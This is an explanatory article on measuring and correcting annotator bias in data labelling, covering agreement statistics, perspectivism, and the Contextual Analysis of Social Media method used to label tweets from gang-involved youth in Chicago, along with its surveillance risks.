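# Baseline readings in data labelling: measuring and correcting annotator bias in text and images

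## What is a baseline reading, and why would a dataset need one?

Data labelling means attaching categories or scores to text, images, video or sound so that people can train and test AI models on them. The people who do this are labellers, though most research papers call them annotators. *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it* (Basile, 2020) lists the parts of a labelling task: a set of items, such as posts or photographs; guidelines on what to look for; a scheme of available labels; and the labellers. The labellers may be specialists, people with relevant life experience, members of the public working through an online platform or, quite often, the researchers' own students and friends. Usually several of them label the same item separately, and someone then combines their answers. This is called aggregation, and the simplest method is a majority vote. *Data Annotation as Measurement*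 (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) uses "gold labels" for the answers, often from experts, that a project treats as the truth, and "silver labels" for the aggregated answers that stand in for it.

Developers train a model on some of the finished labels and test it on others. A misreading that most of the labellers share therefore ends up in both the training and the test labels. If most labellers mistook a gesture of mourning for a threat, the model learns to make the same mistake and scores well for it.

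### One photograph, two readings

Suppose a young man posts a photograph of himself making a hand sign, with the caption "miss you bro". One labeller sees a gang sign, takes the caption as mockery of a dead rival, and chooses the label "threat". Another knows that the poster's friends make this sign in memory of someone who was shot last spring, and chooses "loss". Someone who sees only the two labels can't tell why the labellers disagreed. A third labeller's vote would break the tie, but perhaps in favour of the wrong label.

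A baseline reading is a record of what a labeller thinks an item means before seeing more context or choosing a label. In this case, one person might write "he is mocking a dead rival" and the other "he is grieving for a friend". They disagree about what a gesture means, which somebody from the neighbourhood could explain to them, but they may well agree about how hostile a post must be to count as a threat. The timing matters because a labeller who has already chosen "threat" has some reason to describe the post as threatening, and one who has already read the poster's other messages can no longer say how the post looked without them.

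The photograph is invented, but real cases come close to it. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2022) compared how two social work students and two domain experts labelled 1,851 tweets with images, from a network of users around a young Chicago gang member. The domain experts knew the community the tweets came from through living or working there. In interviews, they distinguished "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows allegiance, from "throwing down" the same sign, which shows contempt. They recognised a handmade card as one sent from prison, and a group of drawn faces as local rappers who had been killed. The students used a method called Contextual Analysis of Social Media, which starts with a baseline interpretation of each post.

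### Four steps from item to label

A labeller has to notice features of the item, interpret them, apply the task's definition to that interpretation, and choose a point on the scheme's scale. People can differ at any of these steps, and so can whole groups, which is how bias enters the labels.

Even careful labellers notice some things more than others. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked the mouse movements of people choosing the best of several responses to a prompt. The labellers re-read a response in roughly half of the trials, most often the one they later chose, and rarely went back to the prompt. Agreement between labellers was higher when they re-read and lower when they took a long time to read. The study does not establish causation, since hard items would also take longer to read.

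Two people who notice the same thing may still interpret it differently, as with the hand sign. Differences between languages can also affect labels. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of Venezuelan image labellers whose "errors" arose because some English words and their Spanish translations cover slightly different sets of objects.

The definition of a label is a separate source of disagreement. The clearest evidence is in *CATs are Fuzzy PETs* (2022), a collection of possible euphemisms whose labellers recorded what each term meant in context as well as whether it was a euphemism. They all took "slim" to mean skinny and "overweight" to mean fat, but they still disagreed on the label for some texts. The purpose labellers attach to a task also affects their labels. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people either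 checked whether an outfit had certain features or judged whether it broke a dress code that banned those features. They were less willing to find a violation than to find the features.

Labellers can also differ in how they use a scale. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), labellers graded camera frames by how far cloud hid the view. When the reference labeller had called a frame "cloudy", labellers called it "obscured" 59% of the time and "cloudy" only 21%, even though written rules distinguished the two grades. Pairs of labellers gave exactly the same grade 47% of the time and were within one grade of each other 79% of the time. They probably saw the same clouds but put the boundary between grades in different places.

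A baseline reading records what the labeller noticed and what it meant to them, while the label applies the definition and the scale. A dataset needs baseline readings mainly because labels alone combine all four steps into a single answer, which makes a fault in the guidelines look much like carelessness by the labeller. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, where experts wanted to sort sentences from commercial documents into mutually exclusive kinds of sales argument. When labellers instead answered nine yes-or-no questions about each sentence, nearly half of the sentences that fitted any kind of argument fitted more than one, so even a careful labeller could not have given those sentences a single right label.

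Researchers use "positionality" to mean how a person's background, identity and experience shape what they notice and how they interpret it. It covers more than demographic categories. Fleisig and colleagues summarise earlier work on hate speech in which race helped predict how a person would label a post, but gender and education did not. Social media habits and opinions about online toxicity helped a great deal.

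### Other things called a baseline

Patton and colleagues use "code baseline" differently, to mean the share of items to which a labeller, or a group of labellers, gives a certain label. A plainer name is the label rate. Someone who marks 5 posts in 100 as threats has a label rate of 5%, and a colleague with a rate of 20% is readier to see threats, or at least to label posts as threats. In machine learning, "baseline" most often means a simple or older model whose score a new one has to beat.

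Neither of these shows what anyone thought an item meant. Two labellers can even have identical label rates without marking any of the same posts.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two labellers each read the same 100 posts and mark 5 as threats, with no post marked by both. They disagree on 10 posts and agree that the other 90 are harmless. Their raw agreement, the share of items with matching labels, is 90%, which seems high given that they didn't agree on a single threat.

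Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, set out the usual remedy, which is to subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Cohen's kappa does this for two labellers:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement comes from the label rates. If each labeller scattered 5 threat labels at random, both would say "threat" with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and both would say "harmless" with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Together that makes 0.905. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so this pair did very slightly worse than chance. The same formula gives quite different results for other pairs:

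| Threats marked by each labeller, out of 100 posts | Marked by both | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 |
| 5 | 4 | 98% | 0.79 |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool of all 200 differ. Ten of those labels are "threat" and 190 are "harmless", so the probability is 2 × 10 × 190 / (200 × 199), or about 0.0955. Observed disagreement is 0.10, so alpha is about −0.047. With two labellers and two possible labels, alpha adds little to kappa. It is more useful in messier projects because it works with any number of labellers, tolerates missing labels, and lets the analyst count a small disagreement on a scale as less serious than a large one.

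Statisticians still argue over what "chance" should mean here. As *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, nobody observes chance agreement directly; it is calculated from a model of how people would label if they were not responding to the items. When one label dominates, kappa and alpha can be low even though the labellers nearly always match. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) notes that such lopsided labels are common in AI safety evaluation, so it reports raw agreement alongside the corrected scores. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which uses a different model of chance and is more stable on lopsided data. For the two labellers who never found the same threat, AC1 is about 0.89.

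The same 100 posts give a kappa of −0.05 and an AC1 of 0.89. Kappa is a much better guide for a project meant to find threats, because a high AC1 mostly reflects the number of harmless posts. The raw count is better still, since it shows that none of the ten threat labels matched.

### Why agreement does not make a reading right

Suppose the next two labellers both come from outside the neighbourhood and read the hand sign, and every similar photograph in the set, as a threat. Their kappa could be 1. Artstein and Poesio compare such labellers to two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both wrong. Agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that repeating the work would give the same result. Showing validity, meaning that the labels capture what they are supposed to capture, requires separate evidence.

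Patton and colleagues' figures show that annotators who agree more do not necessarily label better. On posts about loss, the two students' labels correlated at 0.82 and the two domain experts' at only 0.66. Anyone who judged quality by agreement would prefer the students' labels, although the experts could identify signs and faces from lived experience that the students lacked. The experts also admitted that they had sometimes picked the wrong label by accident.

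Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling teams, and several said that high agreement does not imply correct labels. They aimed for high agreement anyway because reviewers expect it. A set of baseline readings gives reviewers something else to examine. It lets someone with better knowledge see a reading and challenge it, though it cannot prove the reading correct.

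### Applying a rule or giving a view

How much disagreement a project should tolerate depends on what it asked annotators to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive labelling, in which everyone applies one rule from the guidelines, from descriptive labelling, in which each person gives their own view. A company needs prescriptive labels to enforce a content policy, while a researcher needs descriptive ones to learn what different people find hateful.

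They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts with 60 labellers in three groups of 20. One group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. A second group applied detailed guidelines. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition of hate speech.

| Group | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa (a version for many labellers) |
|---|---|---|
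| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition did not bring the control group closer to agreement, and its members seem to have fallen back on their own views. This is a warning for the many projects that supply a sentence or two of instructions and assume that everyone is following the same rule. The 0.78 shows that people can follow detailed guidelines, but not that those guidelines describe hate speech well.

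"Bias" means different things in the two kinds of task. In prescriptive work it is a consistent departure from the rule, and a manager can check for it against the guidelines and retrain the labeller. The rule may itself be unfair, but it is written down and people can object to it. Descriptive work has no such rule, so a labeller who sincerely finds a post hateful has reported their own view correctly. Bias there comes mainly from choosing labellers who do not resemble the population whose opinions the dataset is meant to represent. Avoiding it is expensive. Röttger and colleagues mention one study that collected labels from 641 people and could cover only 15 posts.

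Fleisig and colleagues point out another confusion, between bias in the statistical sense (an estimate that is off target on average) and bias as prejudice. If a project treats the average label as the truth, anyone far from the average is statistically biased, including the one labeller in ten who knows what the hand sign means. If there is any prejudice, it may be in the average label.

### Perspectivism and the single label

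Perspectivism is the view that differing labels on subjective tasks can be valid readings and that datasets should keep them. Basile argued in 2020 that when labels differ because opinions differ, all of them are correct. He asked researchers to publish every individual label and to test models against those labels instead of the majority's. To support this, he simulated ten labellers from two backgrounds labelling 1,000 items. As he made the task more subjective, a model's accuracy on majority labels became a poorer guide to the task's difficulty. Training and testing a separate model on each labeller's answers largely restored the link between accuracy and difficulty. Basile built the split between backgrounds into the data, so the simulation shows what majority voting does to such a split but not how often real tasks contain one. Perspectivism has since gained a regular workshop. NLPerspectives'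 *The 4th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (2025) included a shared competition on learning from disagreement, with successful entries from nine teams.

The older approach assumes that each item has one true answer, which labellers report imperfectly, and there are practical reasons for it. Some people click at random or misread the question, and a dataset that keeps every label includes theirs. Some decisions also require a single answer, as when a moderator must either remove a post or leave it up. Several people interviewed by Harvey and colleagues believed that their items were ambiguous but still needed one label for each. Fleisig and colleagues, who are sympathetic to perspectivism, concede that it remains difficult to separate honest disagreement from poor work, and that most perspectivist papers still score their models against majority labels.

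*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) takes a middle position, in which disagreement is noise on some tasks and signal on others, and researchers should work out where their own task falls. That can be hard to do for a whole task at once, because labellers may be answering different questions about the same item. With the hand sign, what the young man meant has an answer, which he knows, while whether the photograph would frighten people on his street may have a different answer for each person. The label "threat" could answer either question, but "He is mocking a dead rival" plainly answers the first. The claim that every labeller is right is persuasive for the second question and weak for the first.

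## How does the Contextual Analysis of Social Media method use baseline readings?

Contextual Analysis of Social Media, or CASM, is a procedure for labelling posts by people whose language and daily lives the labellers may not share. The labeller writes down what a post seems to mean, looks into its context, and compares the two before choosing a label. Desmond Patton, a social work researcher, developed it at Columbia University with computer scientists and other social workers. They wanted software that could find grief and aggression in tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago, because there were too many posts for outreach workers to read. Patton's team published the full method in a 2020 paper, *Contextual Analysis of Social Media*, and applied it to 5,808 tweets from a network of 279 users.

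The team looked for grief as well as aggression because grief often came first. In 2,256 tweets from 235 users, *Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth* (2018) found that aggressive posts were more likely in the two days after a post about loss. An outreach worker who noticed the post about loss would have time to offer grief counselling. Mistaking mourning for a threat is therefore especially harmful, because the software then learns to flag people as dangerous when they could use help.

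### From translating tweets to checking the labeller

The project began with the Twitter account of Gakirah Barnes, a 17-year-old Chicago gang member who posted over 27,000 tweets between December 2011 and her death in April 2014. In *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence*, Patton, McKeown and colleagues (2016) studied about 800 tweets from her network, from the day a close friend of hers died to a week after her own death. They hired two young men from a Chicago neighbourhood with high rates of violence to translate the tweets. For each one, the men wrote their first reaction, described the tone and explained the language. Two social work students then labelled the tweets, using the translations as a guide, and reached a kappa of 0.62.

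The team called this earlier procedure the Digital Urban Violence Analysis Approach. It already included a first reading, but that reading came from people who knew the neighbourhood, and the team used it much like a dictionary. CASM also asks the students for a first reading, which is useful mainly as evidence about the students themselves. In *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*, Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018) list two changes to the older procedure: they added a baseline step "to uncover annotator bias", and they had domain experts from Chicago neighbourhoods with high rates of violence check the final labels.

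The domain experts remained essential, but their knowledge took some work to draw out. Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, recruited two formerly gang-involved young men through a violence prevention organisation. At first the men did not think of their knowledge as expertise, and they left out whatever seemed obvious to them. The researchers addressed this by having them label tweets with people who didn't know the neighbourhood. The men went on to interpret 185 tweets and explained, for instance, that a clapping-hands emoji could stand for shooting someone. They also recognised a kind of boast in which posters name marijuana after a rival they have supposedly killed, then talk about smoking it.

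Students are likely to have the same trouble with their own first readings. A labeller can easily write "this looks like a threat", but may never think to write "I assume that people who post pictures of guns mean to use them". A baseline reading can only expose assumptions that show up in what the labeller writes.

### Training the labellers

Master's students in social work did most of the detailed labelling. Their training took two to three weeks and covered Chicago, its gangs and their territories, how young people there used Twitter, and the ethics of the work. It included a week of immersion in the social media of the young people they would study. The students then practised on 100 posts, and a trainer corrected their mistakes using the domain experts' interpretations. After that, each student labelled 100 posts a week and met the trainer weekly. At that rate, two separate readings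 of all 5,808 tweets would take about 116 weeks of one student's work.

This training changes what a baseline reading measures. A student who has spent weeks on these accounts already knows about the clapping hands, so their first reading of an official post shows what a trained outsider thinks. It may reveal assumptions the training didn't correct, which is useful to the trainer. It is much weaker evidence of how an untrained online worker would read the same post, and many datasets depend on such workers.

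### The five steps

1. The labeller writes a first reading in their own words, before looking at the context.
2. The labeller searches for context. This means looking up unfamiliar words, emojis and hashtags, then examining the author, the author's peers, any offline event the post refers to, how far the post has spread, and the replies to it.
3. The labeller compares the first reading with what the search turned up, and explains which evidence supports the final interpretation.
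4. The labeller chooses a label. The team began with 26 detailed themes and later merged them into three categories: aggression, loss and other.
5. A domain expert or a senior member of the team reviews the work and settles disagreements.

The 2020 paper gives the example of a photograph of a pointed gun that looks like a threat on a first reading but is a joke in context. If the labeller recorded only "other", nobody could tell whether they had seen the joke at once or only after checking the context. Recording both readings shows that the context changed the labeller's mind. If a second labeller chose "aggression", their notes might show whether they missed the evidence or saw it and still found the picture threatening.

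Context searches don't always succeed. Frey and colleagues describe a tweet in which the poster seems to deny killing someone or knowing the victim. The domain experts recognised it as a line from a song by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. A labeller could have found the song with a search engine, but only if they suspected that the tweet was a quotation.

Patton's team gives two purposes for the baseline step. It is meant to make labellers aware of their assumptions, so that they can allow for them during the rest of the task, and to provide a record to compare with the final interpretation. A written record plainly makes that comparison possible. The first purpose depends on people correcting for an assumption once they have put it into words. Some probably do, but a labeller who has just written "threat" might also look for evidence of a threat or be reluctant to abandon their first answer.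 The team's publications describe the intended effect but report no measurement of it.

Two students labelled each post and a reviewer stepped in when they disagreed, so a misreading that both students shared would not trigger a review. Two other checks could also catch such errors. Frey and colleagues had domain experts label a random sample of posts, and Blandfort and colleagues describe an expert who went through every labeller's work before the weekly meeting. But these checks depended on a few people, and the expert was not always from the neighbourhood. Some reviewers were academics who specialised in social media and violence.

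It is also unclear what the reviewers were supposed to check for. Frey and colleagues write that a post may have no single right meaning, and that their two domain experts sometimes contradicted each other because their life experiences differed. Yet when two students disagreed, the domain expert had to choose the more accurate interpretation. Having an expert choose is defensible when the question is what an emoji means in a particular neighbourhood, but less so when it is how menacing a post feels. Other ways of handling disagreements would keep both answers.

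Agreement between labellers rose over the years. In *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018), Chang, Zhong and colleagues had two people label each of 3,000 tweets from the same community. Before anyone settled the disagreements, kappa was 0.94 for aggression and 0.83 for loss. The improvement on the earlier 0.62 can't be attributed to the baseline step, because the training and the tweets had also changed. Labellers did not agree as closely on every dataset. When Blandfort and colleagues had students and domain experts label 1,851 tweets with images, at least one person saw aggression in 457 tweets, but a majority saw it in only 185.

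### How the labelling platform supports the work

At first the team worked in Excel, which made it hard to see a tweet as a Twitter user would. Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2020), in *Vatas*, introduced a replacement called Visual and Textual Analysis of Social Media (VATAS), a free and open-source web platform. A research group can run VATAS on its own server, so sensitive posts don't have to pass through an outside company. Blandfort (2020), in *Computational Approaches to Subjective Interpretation of Multimedia Messages*, reprints the article, which covers the questions one by one.

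The detailed tasks open with a box where labellers record their first impression, which is what would come to mind if the post appeared in their own feed. They then read instructions for the context search, evaluate their first impression, give evidence for a final interpretation and rephrase the post in standard English. Next, they rate how likely the post is to lead to someone getting hurt, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This threat rating is separate from the label because a post can be aggressive without being a credible threat. The text and image stay on screen throughout.

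VATAS also has quick tasks, in which experts only tick the categories that apply, with no first-impression question. According to the article, the team used the quick labels to train and test software that sorted tweets into loss, aggression, substance use and other. These labels therefore did not go through the baseline step, which was part of the detailed analysis. The team reasoned that experts already had the knowledge they needed to label quickly. That may be true, although Frey and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts' interpretations can also reflect bias, past trauma or upbringing.

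Several features of the platform make the recorded first impression less reliable. A link to the original post is available from the start, and labellers have only their self-discipline to keep them from opening it early. In the detailed tasks, labellers read each user's posts in chronological order, so their "first" impression of a tenth post comes after reading the previous nine. They can also go back and edit completed answers. The context search has no answer box, so readers of the data know only about the evidence that labellers chose to mention later.

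In a more recent and stricter project, *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026), three labellers interpreted messages from cybercrime communities in stages and could not revise an interpretation after moving to the next stage. At one stage they saw the 20 messages before the target and the 20 after it. At the next they could read the whole channel history, search the web, and consult dictionaries and language models. They still had to make the final decision themselves and state their confidence from 0 to 100. They discussed their differences only at the end. The project did not call its method CASM, but its rule kept later knowledge from changing a first reading. Anyone using VATAS could adopt the same rule by changing the code.

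### The classifier test

In the 2020 paper, the team also tested whether the labels helped software sort posts into categories. They trained one such program, called a classifier, on labels that people had assigned with CASM. They trained another on keyword labels, which a program assigns according to the words a post contains. Both classifiers then labelled a set of hand-labelled tweets as aggression, loss or other.

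The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that deserve the flag) with recall (the share of deserving posts that get it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three categories, so the rare category, aggression, counts as much as the very common "other". The scores for "other" can be calculated from the rest.

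| Training labels | Aggression | Loss | Other | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned by people using CASM | 35.56 | 65.49 | 91.73 | 64.26 |
| Assigned by keyword | 21.71 | 49.22 | 85.07 | 52.00 |

The hand labels did better in every category, perhaps because some words associated with aggression or loss are also common in posts about other things. When Chang and colleagues asked their labellers for such words to help build a related system, the answers included "play" and "beat" for aggression and "day" and "king" for loss. Keywords also miss a threat that consists of an emoji or a dead rival's name.

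Still, the test provides little evidence about baseline readings. The two training sets held different tweets, so some of the gap may come from the tweets rather than the labels. The test set was also labelled using CASM, which gave an advantage to the classifier trained on CASM labels.

The most important problem is that no condition left out only the baseline reading. The test compared a whole package of trained students, context searches, baseline readings and expert review with a list of words, so it was unsurprising that the package did better. To measure what the baseline reading contributes, the team would have needed a group of equally trained students who skipped only that step.

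Chang and colleagues had already obtained somewhat better scores on a related set of 4,936 tweets, with 329 examples of aggression and 734 of loss. Context helped their software a little, too. Their neural network reached a macro F1 of 67.9 from the tweet alone and 69.8 when it also received information about the author's recent posts and exchanges with other users. The score for aggression rose from 38.2 to 42.0. All these classifiers are of an older generation, so their scores don't show how well current language models would handle such posts. But the problem with the test labels remains, because a stronger model tested on the same labels would still be marked correct when it repeated the labellers' mistakes.

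### Evidence about the context search

The second step of CASM has better evidence than the first, and that evidence comes from other researchers. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021) had online workers label the same tweets with and without the preceding conversation. The share they labelled abusive fell from 18% without the conversation to 10% with it, a difference of 672 tweets. Among tweets with more than five earlier messages, the share was only 6%. The researchers used the same procedure both times, so the context is the likely reason for the drop. The lower figure may not be more accurate, however, because a long friendly exchange might also lead people to excuse an abusive remark.

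*Why They Link* (2026) tested accuracy more directly by comparing workers' labels with those of experts. Workers had to say why someone had included a link in a post. When the researchers repeated the task with part of the conversation visible, they used the original five workers and five new ones. The new workers are a useful check because the original five could have improved through practice alone. The researchers concluded that context made the labels more accurate. However, the experts were the researchers themselves, not the people who had posted the links.

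Both studies compare labels made with and without context, much as CASM does with interpretations. Neither tests whether writing down a first reading changes the label someone chooses after seeing the context. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could train one group of labellers, randomly assign half of them to write a first reading, give everyone the same context, and compare the final labels with the judgments of people who knew the posters. If the two halves did equally well, the baseline step would still be a useful record, but there would be no reason to think it corrected anyone's bias.

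### Later work

CASM remains closely tied to Patton and the SAFElab, the research group behind the Chicago project. A biographical page at Tech Policy Press, *Desmond Patton*, describes it as a way to bring culture and context into machine learning and computer vision. Members of the group have also continued to study how gang-affiliated Black young people grieve online. An announcement by Penn SP2, the social policy school at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a study of how these young people use text, photographs and emojis to remember the dead. In *Grief in the Time of Social Media*, Allan reports on another study, about the loss people feel when someone close to them goes to prison. These studies examine what the posts express and do not provide the missing test of the baseline step.

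Uptake outside the group looks modest. The University of Turin's record of the *Vatas* article lists nine citations in the Scopus database. Cost is probably one reason. The team recommended cheaper online workers for simple tasks and warned that its approach might not suit very large datasets.

### Better detection and surveillance

The project's own researchers raise the strongest objection to it. Software that recognises aggression more accurately could help an outreach worker prevent a shooting, but it could also help the police watch Black teenagers who have done nothing wrong. Frey and colleagues cite a 2015 survey by a police chiefs' association in which 94.6% of agencies used social media in some way, and note that New York police had monitored children as young as ten online.

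The team became more restrictive over time about who should have its tools. In 2016 it intended to offer them to "government and community organizations" that worked to reduce gang violence. By 2018 Frey and colleagues had decided to share data and methods with community groups but not with law enforcement. They argued that police monitoring already brought people of color into disproportionate contact with the justice system, and that outreach workers would lose the community's trust if their work led to arrests. Chang and colleagues, whose research had some funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, were slightly less restrictive and relied on violence prevention organisations to decide if and when to involve the police.

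Other safeguards protect the people in the data. The researchers encrypted their collection and required outsiders to sign an agreement about its use. Before publishing a tweet, they removed names and changed the wording, then searched for each piece of the new version to check that it did not lead back to the original. Blandfort and colleagues withheld their tweets with images and released only numerical features extracted from them. They also removed users who had made their accounts private. They had asked for informed consent, but nobody replied, and they went ahead with public posts.

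These measures limit what others can do with this team's data. They can do little to stop others from using the method, which is public, or VATAS, which is free for anyone to use, even commercially. A police department could hire its own labellers and build its own system.

Accuracy matters a good deal in that case. The best system in Chang and colleagues' tests had a precision of 38.3% and a recall of 46.4% for aggression. At those rates, it would correctly flag about 150 of the 329 aggressive tweets and wrongly flag about 250 others. A false alarm might lead an outreach worker to have an unnecessary conversation, but it could lead police to investigate a grieving teenager. More careful labels might reduce these mistakes, but they would also make the software more useful for surveillance.

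## What else can reveal how a labeller reads content?

Few projects have the resources for the training, context searches and expert checks that CASM requires, but researchers have tried several other ways to find out how people read the items they label. Some add questions about the item, the topic or the labeller's own life, and one relies entirely on existing labels. Most of these methods need some adapting to provide a baseline reading, because the researchers were not looking for one.

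### A written interpretation beside the label

The simplest method is to ask labellers to write on the labelling form what each item means. *CATs are Fuzzy PETs*, a study of possible euphemisms, did this for 500 short passages from American web pages, each with a marked term such as "between jobs" or "collateral damage". Five labellers, including graduate students of language technology, entered 1 if they considered the term a euphemism and 0 if they did not. They also wrote what they thought the term meant and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. Average agreement on the labels was 71.74%, with an alpha of 0.415.

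The written interpretations help to explain the disagreements. One passage called a Palestinian woman a "freedom fighter". One labeller took this to mean "a person who fights for freedom" and entered 0, while another took it to mean someone who "uses violence to achieve political goals" and entered 1. Labellers also disagreed about standard terms. One found "disabled" patronising while another took it as a broad term for people with a disability, though both knew which people the passage was about. Labellers interpreted "slim" and "overweight" the same way but labelled them differently.

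The evidence from "overweight" is weaker than it looks. The instructions asked for blunt interpretations and used the word as an example, saying that labellers should write something like "fat", so it is no surprise that they all did. The instructions gave no such hint about "slim", which makes it the better example of people sharing a reading and choosing different labels.

The instructions also listed the label before the interpretation. Emotionally charged interpretations usually came with the label "euphemism". The interpretation may have led to the label, or a labeller who had already chosen that label may have looked for something harsh to write in the box. A form that hid the label field until the labeller had written an interpretation would separate these possibilities and make the interpretation a true baseline reading, with almost no extra work.

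Writing a phrase takes only seconds, but someone has to compare all the phrases afterwards. The instructions made this easier by asking for phrases that could replace the marked term in the original sentence. The study gives examples of each kind of disagreement but doesn't count them, so it doesn't show how often different readings were the cause.

### The labeller's opinion of the topic

People's opinions on a topic may affect how they read a sentence about it. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju designed a task to measure this in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*. Online workers label statements on ten controversial topics, such as abortion and capital punishment, as "biased", "neutral" or "I don't know". They have guidelines and several examples of both "biased" and "neutral" statements. Afterwards, they rate their agreement with one central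 claim per topic, such as "Abortion should be legal", on a five-point scale.

Each topic has four statements to label, two that support the central claim and two that oppose it. This balance helps distinguish a slanted labeller from a strict one. Someone who calls all four abortion statements biased may have a low threshold for bias. If someone objects only to the two statements against legal abortion and also supports legal abortion, their opinion could explain the pattern. The researchers predicted that people would tend to call a statement neutral if they agreed with it. They give the example of a sentence that describes abortion as the murder of an embryo or fetus, which an opponent of abortion might consider neutral.

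In this design the opinion questions come last, which lets workers adjust their stated opinions to match the labels they have just given. A project could put the questions first, but that may remind workers which side they are on just before they label. The AXLE interview has the same problem because it asks about labellers' experience before they start.

An earlier experiment, which Hube and colleagues summarise, suggests that labellers' political opinions do not always lead them to excuse their own side. Workers judged the political slant of sentences shown without context. Those who described themselves as moderates saw less bias, while conservatives saw more of both liberal and conservative bias.

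The design paper lists three possible remedies: balancing workers' opinions, making workers aware of their biases, and giving less weight to strongly biased workers. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019) returned to the problem in *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, and later research cites that study as evidence that workers' biases can lower label quality.

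All three remedies depend on assumptions a project would need to check. Balancing works if supporters and opponents make opposite mistakes about equally often. If conservatives see more bias on both sides, adding more of them will also raise the total number of "biased" labels. A reminder works only if people can tell how much their opinion has swayed them, and workers anxious to be fair may overcorrect and judge statements they agree with too harshly. Giving less weight to biased workers is reasonable when everyone is supposed to apply the same rule, as they are here. In a task that asks for people's own views, it would remove some of the views the project set out to collect.

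The survey can't show how anyone read a particular sentence. A supporter of legal abortion who labels the "murder" sentence as biased may have applied the guidelines correctly. If labels correlate with opinions across many workers, someone is departing from the guidelines, but the correlation doesn't identify who. Four statements per topic are also too few to say much about one person, so the method is better suited to comparing groups.

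### Ratings of a word, alone and in a sentence

A more numerical approach is to measure how strongly people connect a word with a property, and whether a sentence around the word changes that. Kolling, Moussa and colleagues did this in *SCRIBE* (2026), as part of a project on how the brain represents meaning. They chose 54 properties, such as movement, harm and pleasantness, and six words for each. For each word, a language model wrote one sentence meant to weaken its association with the property and one meant to strengthen it. For "bus" and movement, the sentences were "The bus was parked at the station" and "The bus sped down the highway".

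The researchers analysed answers from 921 online participants, who each rated 12 or 14 items on a scale from 0 to 6. Each item showed a word and a property, either with one of the two sentences or with no sentence. The researchers dropped one faulty pair, leaving 323 pairs, with about 12 ratings per item.

| What participants saw | Mean rating | Reliability of one rating | Reliability of the average of eight | Ratings needed for a reliability of 0.90 |
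|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word in a sentence meant to weaken the association | 2.67 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 25 |
| Word alone | 3.23 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 14 |
| Word in a sentence meant to strengthen the association | 4.23 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 29 |

The averages moved in the expected direction, and the full ordering held for 46 of the 54 properties. The main exception was a floor effect. When a word already had only a weak association, a weakening sentence made almost no difference (1.78 without it and 1.73 with it).

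Reliability here is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items and not from who happened to rate them. The last two columns follow from the reliability of one rating, r, by a standard formula for the average of n ratings:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.40 and n = 8, this gives 3.2 / 3.8, or 0.84. A single rating is therefore a poor guide to what a word means to people in general, but the average of one or two dozen ratings is quite a good one.

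Ratings were less reliable for words in sentences than for words alone. Kolling and colleagues suggest that people vary more in how they interpret a word in context. That may be right for the weakening sentences. The published figures imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points around an item's average for those sentences, compared with about 1.7 for words alone. The figure was also about 1.7 for strengthening sentences, where there is a simpler explanation. Those sentences pushed most items towards the top of the scale, so the items differed less from one another, and smaller differences between items lower reliability even if people disagree no more than before.

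A spread of 1.7 points is large on a scale from 0 to 6, and it appeared for common words such as "bus", "dinner" and "thunder". People's everyday concepts may differ considerably. But nobody rated the same item twice, so the spread also includes variation from haste, guesswork and changes of mood.

Each participant also saw a given pair in only one condition, so no one rated "bus" both alone and in a sentence. The study therefore shows that context changed the average, but not how much it changed any one person's reading. Having the same people rate a word both ways would show this, although they might remember their first rating and try to be consistent with it.

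A labelling project could use the method to check whether people from two neighbourhoods associate an emoji with harm equally strongly, first by itself and then in a post. Participants in the study received $2 for about ten minutes, or roughly 15 cents a rating. At that rate, a reliable average from each group would cost about $2 for an emoji alone and about $4 for one in a post, before platform fees. A project could afford this for a few dozen disputed terms but probably not for every post.

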